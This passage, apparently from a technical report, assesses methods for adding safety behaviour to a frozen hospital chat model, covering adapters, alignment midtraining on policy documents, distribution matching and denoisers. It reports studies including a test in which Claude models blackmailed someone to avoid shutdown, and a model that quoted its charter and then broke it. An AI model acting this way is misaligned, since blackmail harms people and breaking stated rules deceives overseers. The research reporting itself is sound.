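$$\Omega = \Theta + \alpha \Psi,$$

which is the intact instruction-tuned model plus a domain adapter trained elsewhere. Guerra and colleagues used this arrangement for the scores above. When they instead trained the domain adapter directly on the instruction-tuned models, its full-strength score stayed below that of the unadapted model at every checkpoint. The hospital could follow the same course if the developer of its model has also released the base version. Both studies used LoRA or a close relative, but engineers could scale a bottleneck module in the same way by multiplying its correction by $\alpha$.

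### What the loss leaves out

Even a domain adapter that leaves the model's other abilities intact has not learned anything about safety. Let $q$ be the distribution of the hospital's medical text. The expected loss over that text splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[-\log p_{\theta,\phi}(x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\theta,\phi}\big).$$

The first part, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the modules. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. Both are averages over medical text, so the tax question has almost no effect on the loss. Two add-ons could predict the medical corpus equally well, yet one might lead the model to answer the tax question and the other to refuse it.

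Making medical text more likely necessarily makes other text less likely only when both follow the same opening words. After a question about income tax, the probabilities of all possible replies still add up to one, and the medical loss does not determine how the model divides that probability among them. An objective has to use off-domain inputs to control how the model responds to them, as distribution matching does.

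Training on domain text may also give the assistant better material for a harmful answer to the prescription question. A pharmacy guideline on detecting forged prescriptions may describe how people alter them, and the loss rewards the model for predicting that passage just as it does for predicting the side effects of metformin. Seth and colleagues found that refusals fell after harmless medical training, which shows that good domain text offers no protection by itself.

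### Knowing a rule and acting on it

The policy corpus describes what the assistant should do. Suppose the hospital's manual contains the sentence "The assistant must not help anyone obtain controlled drugs improperly." Next-token training makes the end of that sentence more likely after its beginning, but the hospital wants a refusal to become more likely after the prescription question. The sentence contains neither the question nor the refusal, so the model has to generalise from a statement about its behaviour to the behaviour itself.

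Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how reliably this happens. Alignment midtraining means continuing a base model's next-token training on documents about how it should behave, before teaching it to chat. They invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher assigns each trading run to one of several competing crews, either by a charter's rules or by lowest cost. They trained all the weights of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about the charter. After general chat training, they trained a LoRA adapter on 8,192 worked assignments in which the charter and the lowest cost always gave the same choice.

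In new cases where the charter conflicted with choosing the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the last stage with 164 of the worked assignments (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew against the charter, that fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions recalled the charter's clauses and said they preferred rules over profit at about the same rate. In a further reinforcement learning test, a Gemma-4 model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. Asking the assistant about its policy would therefore be a poor safety test.

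In another of their experiments, which is closer to the hospital's situation, the worked assignments all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, GLM followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. For Gemma-3-27B the figures were 37% and 26%. Both gains shrank when Baines and colleagues removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, which make up most of a policy manual. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting.

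A model can also act on rules that it cannot state. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted agents to follow long business policies without reading them in every prompt. They used a language model to turn each policy into paraphrases, questions with answers, and scenarios that apply the rules. They then trained the agent by next-token prediction on this text together with worked solutions to tasks, and after that on the worked solutions alone. The table shows the results for Qwen-3-32B with the most complicated rules. "Policy first" means the agent went through the prediction stage.

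| Training | Tasks completed | Score on questions about the policy (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 solutions | 1% | 0 |
| Policy first, then 1,000 solutions | 16% | 59 |
| 30,000 solutions | 36% | 0 |
| Policy first, then 30,000 solutions | 47% | 13 |
| None, full policy in the prompt | 53% | 76 |

An agent trained on 30,000 solutions without the prediction stage completed over a third of the tasks but could not answer questions about the policy. Among agents that had the prediction stage, those trained on more solutions completed more tasks but gave worse answers about the policy. The prediction stage improved task completion, most of all when solutions were scarce. Part of this benefit came from the scenarios, since removing them lowered task completion after 1,000 solutions from 16% to 9%.

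Putting the policy in the prompt worked even better for this model, but not for the older Qwen-2.5-32B, which completed 1% of the tasks that way and 85% after the full training. A prompt is also easier to update. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained Qwen-3 agent a replacement policy in its prompt, it completed only 5% of the tasks. A hospital that revises its manual would probably have to train the modules again.

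### Documents about how the model should behave

Other teams have measured changes in values and conduct rather than success at rule-bound tasks. In the experiment closest to an add-on, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*) trained LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as the hospital's model, with about 2,500 documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from templates. A typical document cited research supposedly showing that ordinary assistant training leads an AI to feel empathy for nonhuman beings.

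On a 26-question test of compassion towards animals, graded by another language model, the document-trained model scored 76.8% and a model trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40.4%. The comparison is uneven because the documents supplied 5.12 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. A fairer comparison used the same procedure with documents about urban density. The model trained on those documents scored 44.8%, while the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% in this comparison. This 11-point difference is better evidence that the content of the documents mattered.

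The effect did not last through 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning, after which the document-trained model scored 52.2% and the answer-trained one 51.7%. This matters less if engineers train the add-on last, on a model that can already chat. But the hospital would then be training on documents after instruction tuning, and that order weakened two of the three models in the RE-Adapt experiments. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found no significant change in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training), though they ran that test only once per model.

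The largest reported improvement in conduct comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on generated documents about the company's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. In one test, where the model could blackmail someone at a fictional company to avoid being shut down, the stories and documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models also trained on general chat transcripts, but these were meant to teach only the chat format.

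Documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material in chat form, but the advantage was less clear on open-ended questions about conduct. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations alone, using about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values.

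OpenAI reported much less success in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It trained one model, similar in size to o4-mini, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs choose to behave well, and a second model on documents about AIs that behave badly. Both were then trained in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, as expected. On most of the chat tests, the two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. The three models' average scores on tests where the model acts as an agent were indistinguishable.

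If a model simply imitates what it reads, documents about bad behaviour should not improve it. OpenAI suggests that stories about AIs behaving well or badly may both make alignment more prominent to the model. The disagreement with Anthropic may be smaller than it looks. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on good behaviour did perform better. Anthropic's documents also explained principles, whereas OpenAI's told stories about particular choices.

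McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about desirable traits and then on chats. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, they credit the chat stage with making the traits robust.

### Where self-supervision ends

All of these policy and behaviour experiments used a self-supervised loss in the document stage. Language models wrote large collections of new text for each experiment, and no team relied on a policy document alone. This approach needs no labelled harmful prompts, but someone has to decide what the documents should assert, and some of the documents effectively contain demonstrations. The table separates what each model learned by predicting text from what it learned from examples of good answers or actions.

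| Study | Predicted text | Examples of answers or actions | Backbone frozen during prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about the charter, many with worked examples | General chats, then 8,192 assignments | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Text generated from the policy, plus worked solutions | 1,000 to 30,000 worked solutions | Unclear |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents about compassionate AI | None before the first test, then ordinary instruction data | Yes |
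| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | General chat transcripts | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Stories about AI choices | Reasoning tasks, no safety training | Unclear |

Only Brazilek and Tidmarsh clearly combined a frozen backbone with a purely predictive objective and measured the result before adding any chat examples. Their adapters changed the values the model expressed, which is quite different from getting it to refuse the prescription question.

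The other way to use a policy is to turn it into labelled examples. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this to test guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that check requests and answers for harmful content. The team collected over 150 policies from eight areas, including finance, law and education, and used GPT-4o to extract more than 1,000 rules. Language models with weak or no safety training then wrote examples that break a given rule, and a further prompt produced a safe counterpart to each on the same topic. The finished dataset has more than 100,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe.

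For the hospital's rule on controlled drugs, the unsafe example might be the prescription question, and its counterpart might ask how pharmacists verify an oxycodone prescription. Nobody has to label the pair by hand, because the instruction given to the generator determines the labels. But training still uses labels, so the signal no longer comes from the policy text alone. If the generator misunderstands a rule, every example for that rule may be wrong.

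In return, the pair shows directly which medical request is acceptable and which is not. General safety training does not reliably teach that distinction. Kang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard 4, a guardrail model from Meta, caught 76% of the unsafe cybersecurity examples but only 4% of those based on the EU's AI Act.

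## Matching off-domain hidden states to in-domain ones

Unlike prediction on medical text, distribution matching also trains on off-domain text. Engineers run medical and off-domain text through the model and train the modules until the two sets of hidden states are statistically alike. This does not determine which medical state each off-domain question should map to.

### The missing pairs

Suppose the hospital had a list of off-domain hidden states $h_i$, each with the in-domain state $t_i$ that it should become. Training the map $f$ that the modules compute would then be ordinary regression:

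$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|f(h_i) - t_i\|^2.$$

Nobody can write that list of pairs, because an off-domain question has no single in-domain equivalent. For example, "Can I deduct my home office from my income tax?" could be paired with a patient's question about claiming home equipment on insurance, which has a similar topic. It could also be paired with a medical question that the assistant declines, or with the metformin question, which is about as long and equally harmless. Training on each pairing would produce a different map, and the domain corpus gives no reason to prefer one.

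Paired hidden states exist when the same input can go through a model twice. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) attached a module that made frozen Qwen2.5 models better at a reasoning task. The module's edits to the hidden states disturbed a separate score, computed from those states, that measured whether the prompt contained enough information to answer. To correct this, the researchers ran each training prompt with the module on and off, and trained a small bottleneck network to turn the edited state back into the unedited one. Denoisers are trained on similar pairs, made by deliberately corrupting states. But a tax question has no original medical version, so its hidden state has no in-domain counterpart to recover.

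Matching avoids the problem by comparing whole sets of hidden states. Someone must still sort text into two collections, which is a weak form of labelling, and decide where borderline cases belong, such as a question about deducting medical expenses.

The two collections may differ in more than subject. If the off-domain collection consists of user requests and the hospital's corpus contains few, a matching loss will treat the question format as part of being off-domain, and the modules may move the hidden states of the metformin question along with those of the tax question. The hospital would need similar kinds of text in both collections, such as medical textbooks and accounting textbooks.

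### Comparing averages with a kernel

The crudest way to match two sets is to give them the same average, but sets with the same average can still have very different shapes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares averages after converting each state $h$ into a much longer list of features, $\phi(h)$. For $n$ in-domain states $s_i$ and $m$ mapped off-domain states $t_j$, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, write the loss as

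$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\phi(s_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\phi(t_j)\Big\|^2.$$

The computer never has to calculate $\phi$. Expanding the square leaves only products of the form $\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)$, and a kernel function $k(a,b)$ gives these directly:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,i'}k(s_i,s_{i'}) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,j'}k(t_j,t_{j'}) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(s_i,t_j).$$

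A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b)=\exp(-\|a-b\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for distant ones. The last term lowers the discrepancy when the modules move off-domain states near in-domain ones, and the middle term raises it when they crowd all the off-domain states together. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

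The kernel width $\sigma$ strongly affects the training signal. For one in-domain state and one off-domain state at a distance of 4, the loss with $\sigma=1$ is 1.999, and moving the off-domain state a quarter of the way toward the in-domain one lowers it only to 1.978, so training gets almost no signal. With $\sigma=4$, the same move lowers the loss from 0.79 to 0.49. But a wide kernel is less sensitive to fine differences, so multi-kernel MMD combines several widths.

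A safety map should also leave medical states where they are, which MMD alone does not ensure. One way to write the full objective is

$$L = \text{MMD}^2\big(\{s_i\},\{f(h_j)\}\big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|f(s_i)-s_i\|^2.$$

The first term uses the in-domain states unmapped, as a fixed target. The second term penalises any movement of the hidden states for questions like the metformin one, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

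### Matching against a domain classifier

Adversarial matching replaces the kernel with a small classifier, trained alongside the modules. Let $D(h)$ be its estimate of the probability that a state came from off-domain text. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{dom}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \log D(t_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1-D(s_i)\big).$$

The optimiser adjusts the classifier to lower this loss and the modules to raise it. If the classifier gives every state a probability of one half, it can no longer tell the domains apart, though a stronger classifier might still be able to.

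*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does both adjustments in one step with a gradient reversal layer between the hidden states and the classifier. On the forward pass the layer changes nothing. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −1:

$$R(x) = x, \qquad \frac{dR}{dx} = -I.$$

Suppose the classifier computes $D(t) = 1/(1+e^{-u\cdot t})$ for some learned vector $u$. The gradient of $-\log D(t)$ with respect to $t$ is $-(1-D(t))\,u$. Ordinary training would move $t$ along $u$, making it easier to recognise as off-domain. Reversing the gradient's sign moves $t$ against $u$, towards the side that the classifier treats as medical.

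The factor $1-D(t)$ is a problem because it makes the push forty times weaker when the classifier gives an off-domain state a probability of 0.99 than when it gives 0.6. Medical and tax texts are easy to tell apart, so the modules may get very little guidance at the start, when they have to move the states furthest.

### UDApter

The closest forerunner of the proposed map dates from 2023. Malik, Kashyap and colleagues (2023), in *UDAPTER*, froze BERT-base, a small language model, and placed a bottleneck module after the feed-forward part of every block. They had labelled examples from one domain, the source, and unlabelled text from another, the target. Text from both domains passed through the modules, and the matching loss added up the multi-kernel discrepancy over all $L$ blocks:

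$$L_{\text{div}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{MMD}\big(\text{source states after module } l,\ \text{target states after module } l\big).$$

In the two-step version, the modules first learned from this loss alone, without any task labels. Malik and colleagues then froze them and trained a second set of modules on top, using the labelled source examples. The joint version has only one set of modules and a combined loss,

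$$L = w\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{div}}, \qquad w = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. Matching has all the weight at the start, about half after a tenth of the training and just over 1% at the midpoint. Malik and colleagues chose a fading weight because too much matching made training unstable.

The experiments covered every pairing among five kinds of Amazon review, classified as positive or negative, and every pairing among five genres in MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average F1, a classification score out of 100, on the target domain.

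| Method | Amazon | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with target labels | 87.40 | 79.02 |
| Modules trained on source labels, no matching | 83.72 | 74.45 |
| Modules with adversarial matching | 81.91 | 73.16 |
| UDApter, two-step | 84.60 | 74.89 |
| UDApter, joint | 85.16 | 74.98 |

MMD matching added about a point on Amazon and half a point on MNLI. Adversarial matching in the same kind of module did worse than no matching. In every case, most of the gap to a model trained with target labels remained.

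Malik and colleagues also found that BERT's lower layers already produced similar states for both domains, and that the differences appeared in the higher layers. Removing the modules from the first six layers left performance about the same. If larger models behave like BERT, the hospital could apply its map only to the upper blocks.

The two-step version of UDApter most resembles the safety map, since its matching stage uses no task labels. The important difference is that UDApter then trains a second set of modules and the classifier on whatever states the matching produced, while the hospital's frozen blocks must process the moved states with weights set before the map existed.

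### Matching against simple prediction training

In *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024) tested whether matching is worthwhile. They compared it with training a model to predict masked words in unlabelled text from both domains and then training it on the source labels. They used T5 v1.1 base, a small model that generates its answers as text, and trained only the scaling factors of (IA)³. Over 20 pairs of Amazon domains, the joint version of UDApter, which uses matching, averaged 89.0% accuracy and masked-word training averaged 89.3%, which was not a significant difference. Over 20 pairs of MNLI genres, UDApter averaged 70.2% and masked-word training 74.1%.

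UDApter was also less reliable. The standard deviation across three runs was below 2 points on 37 of the 40 pairs, but between 16 and 23 on the other three. For the transfer from fiction to government documents, accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 23.4 points, so a single training run could produce either a good map or a useless one.

Matching can mix up classes, as a plot of the states after one bad run shows. Clothing reviews, the source domain, formed separate positive and negative clusters, but both positive and negative film reviews, the target domain, moved into the negative clothing cluster. Uppaal and colleagues point out that MMD uses no labels, so it can pull target states to the nearest source cluster whatever their class. The match was also poor overall, since the film reviews should have spread over both clusters. The equivalent failure in a safety map would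 put both harmless and harmful off-domain requests among medical questions that the model answers.

Prediction training, by contrast, left the two domains' hidden states visibly separate in a similar plot, yet the model still transferred what it had learned. Good transfer therefore does not require bringing the two sets of states together.

Matching did much worse on larger models. For the same transfer from clothing to film reviews, UDApter's accuracy fell from about 80% with the base model to 65.2% with a 3-billion-parameter T5 and 51.8% with T0, an instruction-tuned model of the same size. Guessing would score about 50%. Prediction training reached 92.0% and 93.8% on the two larger models. Uppaal and colleagues suspect that the aims of matching and instruction tuning conflict. If so, matching would be a poor fit for the hospital's chat model.

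The collapse may simply be a result of the batch size, since the larger models were trained on batches of one. If each step compares a single state $s$ from one domain with a single state $t$ from the other, the MMD loss reduces to $2-2k(s,t)$, and the best way to minimise it over many steps is to make all states identical. Model size alone can't explain the collapse, because UDApter scored 84.8% and 81.8% with the same two models when they had only 32 labelled examples.

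The variant most relevant to the safety map is one that Uppaal and colleagues trained in two phases, first to match hidden states and then on labels. It scored 68.7% on the clothing-to-film transfer, compared with 81.3% for the version trained on both jointly. A model whose prediction training included only clothing reviews scored 76.5%. Malik and colleagues' two-step UDApter did nearly as well as their joint one, but it trained a separate set of modules for the task. It seems that matching alone can leave states in an arrangement that later training on the same weights doesn't repair.

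### When matching helps a frozen model

The 2026 study by Tran and colleagues used four frozen backbones: three general text-embedding models and FinBERT, which had been pretrained on financial text. The team trained a small network on top of each to classify labelled product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with or without a matching loss, and then tested it on financial news. The contrastive loss in the last row pulls together reviews with the same label and separates those with different labels. Scores are macro F1, from 0 to 1.

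| Added loss | General, 0.6B | General, 4B | General, 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| Adversarial | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Adversarial + MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |

The smallest model's score doubled with both matching losses. However, its starting score of 0.309 was below the 0.38 it would get by labeling every item positive, so the matching improved a classifier that had failed completely. The contrastive loss, which uses only labels from the reviews, helped that model more than either matching loss did alone.

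With FinBERT, adversarial matching lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues suggest that it removed the features that distinguish financial text from other text, which make FinBERT useful. They conclude that matching helps when the backbone encodes little information about the target domain and can do harm when it encodes a lot. On film reviews, which resemble the training reviews, no combination of losses raised any model's score by more than 0.003.

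The financial test set had only 93 items, and each score comes from one run, except for the 8-billion-parameter model. The matching losses also used the test items, without their labels. But if the pattern holds, it is evidence against the safety map, because the hospital's general model has probably learned a good deal about both medicine and tax. The network also acted on the final embedding, so no frozen block had to process the moved states.

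Luo and colleagues tested adversarial matching on a module much like the proposed ones. They added a domain classifier with gradient reversal to the bottleneck network that restores unedited states. The classifier was trained to distinguish states from the training task from states from HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion problems. They then measured how well the restored states separated HellaSwag prompts with enough information from those without it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with enough information scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it, so 0.5 is chance.

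| Weight of the adversarial loss | AUROC on HellaSwag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.879 |
| 0.1 | 0.877 |
| 0.3 | 0.784 |
| 1.0 | 0.833 |

These scores are averages over three seeds on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The unedited states scored 0.919, and the edited states scored 0.836 without restoration. At a weight of 0.3, the network therefore produced a worse score than leaving the states alone. Luo and colleagues conclude that forcing the domains together erased part of the signal that the score depends on. Whether a prompt contains enough information is a different question from whether it is harmful, but refusal also depends on information in the hidden states that a matching loss does not reward the network for keeping.

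### Two perfect matches with opposite meanings

Even a map that matches the two domains exactly can get the meaning wrong. Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. In-domain states follow a normal distribution centred at $(0,0)$ and off-domain states one centred at $(4,0)$, both with a variance of 1 in each direction. Now compare a shift with a reflection:

$$f_{\text{shift}}(x,y) = (x-4,\; y), \qquad f_{\text{reflect}}(x,y) = (4-x,\; y).$$

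The shift and the reflection both turn the off-domain distribution into exactly the in-domain one, so the discrepancy is zero and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But they send the state $(5,0)$ to different points, the shift to $(1,0)$ and the reflection to $(-1,0)$.

Suppose also that the frozen model answers when the first coordinate is positive and refuses when it is negative, and that this is correct for medical requests. For off-domain requests, suppose the first coordinate is above 4 for harmless ones and below 4 for harmful ones. Without a map, the model answers nearly all off-domain requests, because nearly all have a positive first coordinate. With the shift, it answers the harmless requests and refuses the harmful ones. The reflection has the same matching loss as the shift, but it makes the model refuse the harmless requests and answer the harmful ones.

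Any rotation around the centre also gives a perfect match, and real hidden states have thousands of dimensions in which to rotate. A designer could choose among these maps by penalising movement. The average squared distance is 16 for the shift and 20 for the reflection, so the penalty would select the shift. This works here because the nearest arrangement happens to be the right one, but in the bad run that Uppaal and colleagues plotted, moving to the nearest cluster was the mistake.

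The same difficulty appears in theoretical work on classifiers. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which a match with the highest possible target error and one with the lowest look identical in the observed data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem where matching produces a classifier worse than random guessing, although training on the source domain without matching would have worked on the target too. A designer has to assume which states correspond, and cannot confirm that assumption from unlabelled text.

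### The error bound behind matching

The usual justification for matching is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}(c)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(c)$ be the shares of in-domain and off-domain inputs on which a classifier $c$ is wrong. For every classifier in a chosen family $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{off}}(c) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{in}}(c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{c' \in \mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_{\text{in}}(c') + \varepsilon_{\text{off}}(c')\big].$$

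The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference between the two domains in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. Matching aims to reduce this term. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on both domains. It depends on the correct answers for off-domain inputs, which a matching loss does not use, so matching cannot be used to reduce it deliberately.

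In the two-coordinate example, let $c$ be the frozen model's choice between answering and refusing, which is always correct in-domain. Both maps bring the divergence to zero. After the shift, $\lambda$ is also zero, so the bound guarantees no off-domain errors. After the reflection, the two domains have identical states with opposite correct answers. Any classifier's error rates on the two domains then add up to 1, so $\lambda=1$ and the bound allows an off-domain error rate of 1, which is the model's actual rate.

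Matching can also raise $\lambda$. Before any mapping, a classifier could handle both domains by answering when the first coordinate is between 0 and 2 or above 4. Its combined error would be about 0.045, and the reflection raises that to 1. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which one function makes no errors in either domain before alignment, but after a perfect alignment every classifier has a large combined error. The lower a classifier's error on one domain, the higher its error on the other. Malik and colleagues' summary of the bound in the UDApter paper includes the source error and the divergence but omits $\lambda$.

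The first term, $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$, is high if the assistant often helps with requests like the prescription question. Even a perfect match then only brings off-domain requests to the same level.

### From accuracy to safety

Researchers built these methods to make classifiers more accurate on unlabelled text. None of the experiments with UDApter, its rivals or the sentiment models measured refusals. All of them also used labelled source examples to teach the system what the matched states should mean. The hospital has no such examples, so it must hope that the frozen model's existing behaviour on medical text provides that meaning.

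However, if the mapped off-domain states perfectly match the distribution of the hospital's medical states, the model refuses the same share of both. Suppose that 2% of the medical states lie in a region where the model refuses, that it answers everywhere else, and that 30% of off-domain requests are harmful. Of every 100 off-domain requests, the model then refuses two. Even if both are harmful, it still answers 28 of the 30 harmful requests.

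Malik and colleagues acknowledge the general point, citing earlier work which found that aligning the overall distributions is not enough unless the class proportions also match. This hardly matters for a sentiment dataset with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but it matters a great deal when the reference text is a medical library that contains almost nothing the model would refuse. The hospital could correct the proportions by adding harmful medical requests to the in-domain collection, but it would then need the labelled prompts that the add-on was supposed to make unnecessary.

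## Restoring hidden states with denoisers and density models

Distribution matching needs a collection of off-domain text, and its results depend on what that collection contains. Engineers can train a denoiser on in-domain text alone. They take a hidden state from the medical corpus, add random noise, and train the denoiser to recover the original. In use, the denoiser processes every hidden state as if it were a medical state with noise added.

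The module is trained on hidden states damaged with artificial noise, but the tax question differs from a medical question in subject. The method therefore works only if the module also does something useful when the subject changes.

### Why a denoiser moves states towards denser regions

Let $h$ be an in-domain hidden state with probability density $p$, and let $y = h + \sigma\varepsilon$ be its corrupted copy, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The denoiser $D$ learns by minimising

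$$L_{\text{denoise}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D(h + \sigma\varepsilon) - h\|^2.$$

Many different originals $h$ could have produced the same $y$. The denoiser minimizes the squared error by outputting their average, weighted by how probable each one is given $y$, so the best denoiser is $D^*(y) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid y]$.

To see where that average lies, write the density of the corrupted states as

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(h)\,\varphi_\sigma(y-h)\,dh,$$

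where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. The gradient of $\varphi_\sigma(y-h)$ with respect to $y$ is $\varphi_\sigma(y-h)\,(h-y)/\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (h-y)\,p(h)\,\varphi_\sigma(y-h)\,dh.$$

Dividing by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the integral into an average over the possible originals:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(y) = y + \sigma^2\,\nabla\log p_\sigma(y).$$

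The last equation is Tweedie's formula. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Robbins credited it to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, and Miyasawa published it independently in 1961. The gradient of the log density points in the direction where the density rises fastest, so the best denoiser moves a state towards states that are more common in the domain. The module learns this direction from examples, without having to estimate the density itself.

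### How far one pass goes

Suppose hidden states have a single coordinate, in-domain states are normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrupted states then have a variance of 1.25, and the slope of their log density at $y$ is $-y/1.25$. Tweedie's formula gives

$$D^*(y) = y - 0.25\cdot\frac{y}{1.25} = 0.8\,y.$$

Each pass shrinks an off-domain state by a fifth. A state at 10 moves to 8 after one pass and takes eight passes to fall below 2, which is within two standard deviations of the centre.

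The same eight passes also move states within the domain closer together. The states of two medical questions that start 1 apart end up 0.17 apart, which may be too close for the later blocks to distinguish. Training with more noise doesn't solve this. With a standard deviation of 2, one pass takes the state from 10 to 2, but it also multiplies every difference between medical questions by 0.2.

With many coordinates, the correction depends on the direction. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows that if in-domain states follow a normal distribution with variance $\lambda$ along some principal direction, the best denoiser multiplies deviations in that direction by

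$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}.$$

For noise of 0.5, this factor is 0.04 where $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.94 where $\lambda = 4$. A single pass would therefore remove almost all of the difference between tax and medical text if it lies in a direction where medical text hardly varies, but very little if medical text varies a lot in that direction.

Image generators avoid the shrinking by denoising in many small steps, each for a slightly lower noise level. As the steps become very small, the total factor in the one-dimensional example approaches $1/\sqrt{1+T^2}$, where $T$ is the starting noise level. Starting at 0.5 gives a factor of 0.89, which returns the noisy in-domain states to their original spread but moves the off-domain state only from 10 to 8.9. Bringing the off-domain state down to 2 requires a starting level of about 4.9. If engineers first add that much noise, it swamps the differences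 between medical questions because it is nearly five times as large.

The analysis above describes the best possible denoiser. An actual network is trained only on states near the domain, and a state at 10 is about nine standard deviations from the centre of the noisy training states. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that gradient estimates can be inaccurate in regions with few samples. Training at several noise levels helps because the largest ones put examples further out, but it cannot supply examples of the particular way tax questions differ from medical ones.

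### The average of several originals

Because the best denoiser outputs an average, its output may not resemble any in-domain state. *Principles and Practice* illustrates this with a domain that has only two possible states, $-1$ and $+1$. The best denoiser is then

$$D^*(y) = \tanh(y/\sigma^2),$$

which sends a state at 0 to 0, halfway between the two.

Suppose the model answers when its hidden state is at $+1$ and refuses when it is at $-1$. With noise of 0.5, the denoiser moves a state at 0.1 to 0.38, then to 0.91, and the state soon settles near $+1$. A state at $-0.1$ settles near $-1$. Whether the model answers or refuses therefore depends on the initial sign of the state, whether or not the request is harmful. With noise of 1, repeated passes pull both states to 0, where the domain has no states.

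Hidden states in a real model can have a similar structure. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and found that the model's hidden states traced a curve as the mean changed. They then moved states in a straight line, halfway from those for a mean of 300 to those for 700. The model's predictions centred on 500 as intended, but spread much more widely than they should. When they moved the states along the curve instead, the spread stayed close to the target. A denoiser that averages over a long stretch of such a curve has the same problem as the straight line, because the average of points on a curve usually lies off it.

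### Passes separated by frozen blocks

An add-on with a module after each of 32 blocks makes 32 passes, but a frozen block changes the state between consecutive passes. The eight passes in the example apply one denoiser repeatedly to one state with nothing in between, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

The attention part of that block draws on the other tokens in the question, which also carry information about tax. If each block adds 1 unit of off-domain content back, one pass and one block turn a deviation $e$ into

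$$0.8\,e + 1.$$

A deviation of 10 falls to 9, then 8.2, and eventually levels off at 5, no matter how many blocks follow. A block can also stretch an existing deviation, and stretching it by a factor of 1.25 cancels the effect of the pass completely. Frozen blocks might equally well shrink deviations, and then fewer passes would be enough.

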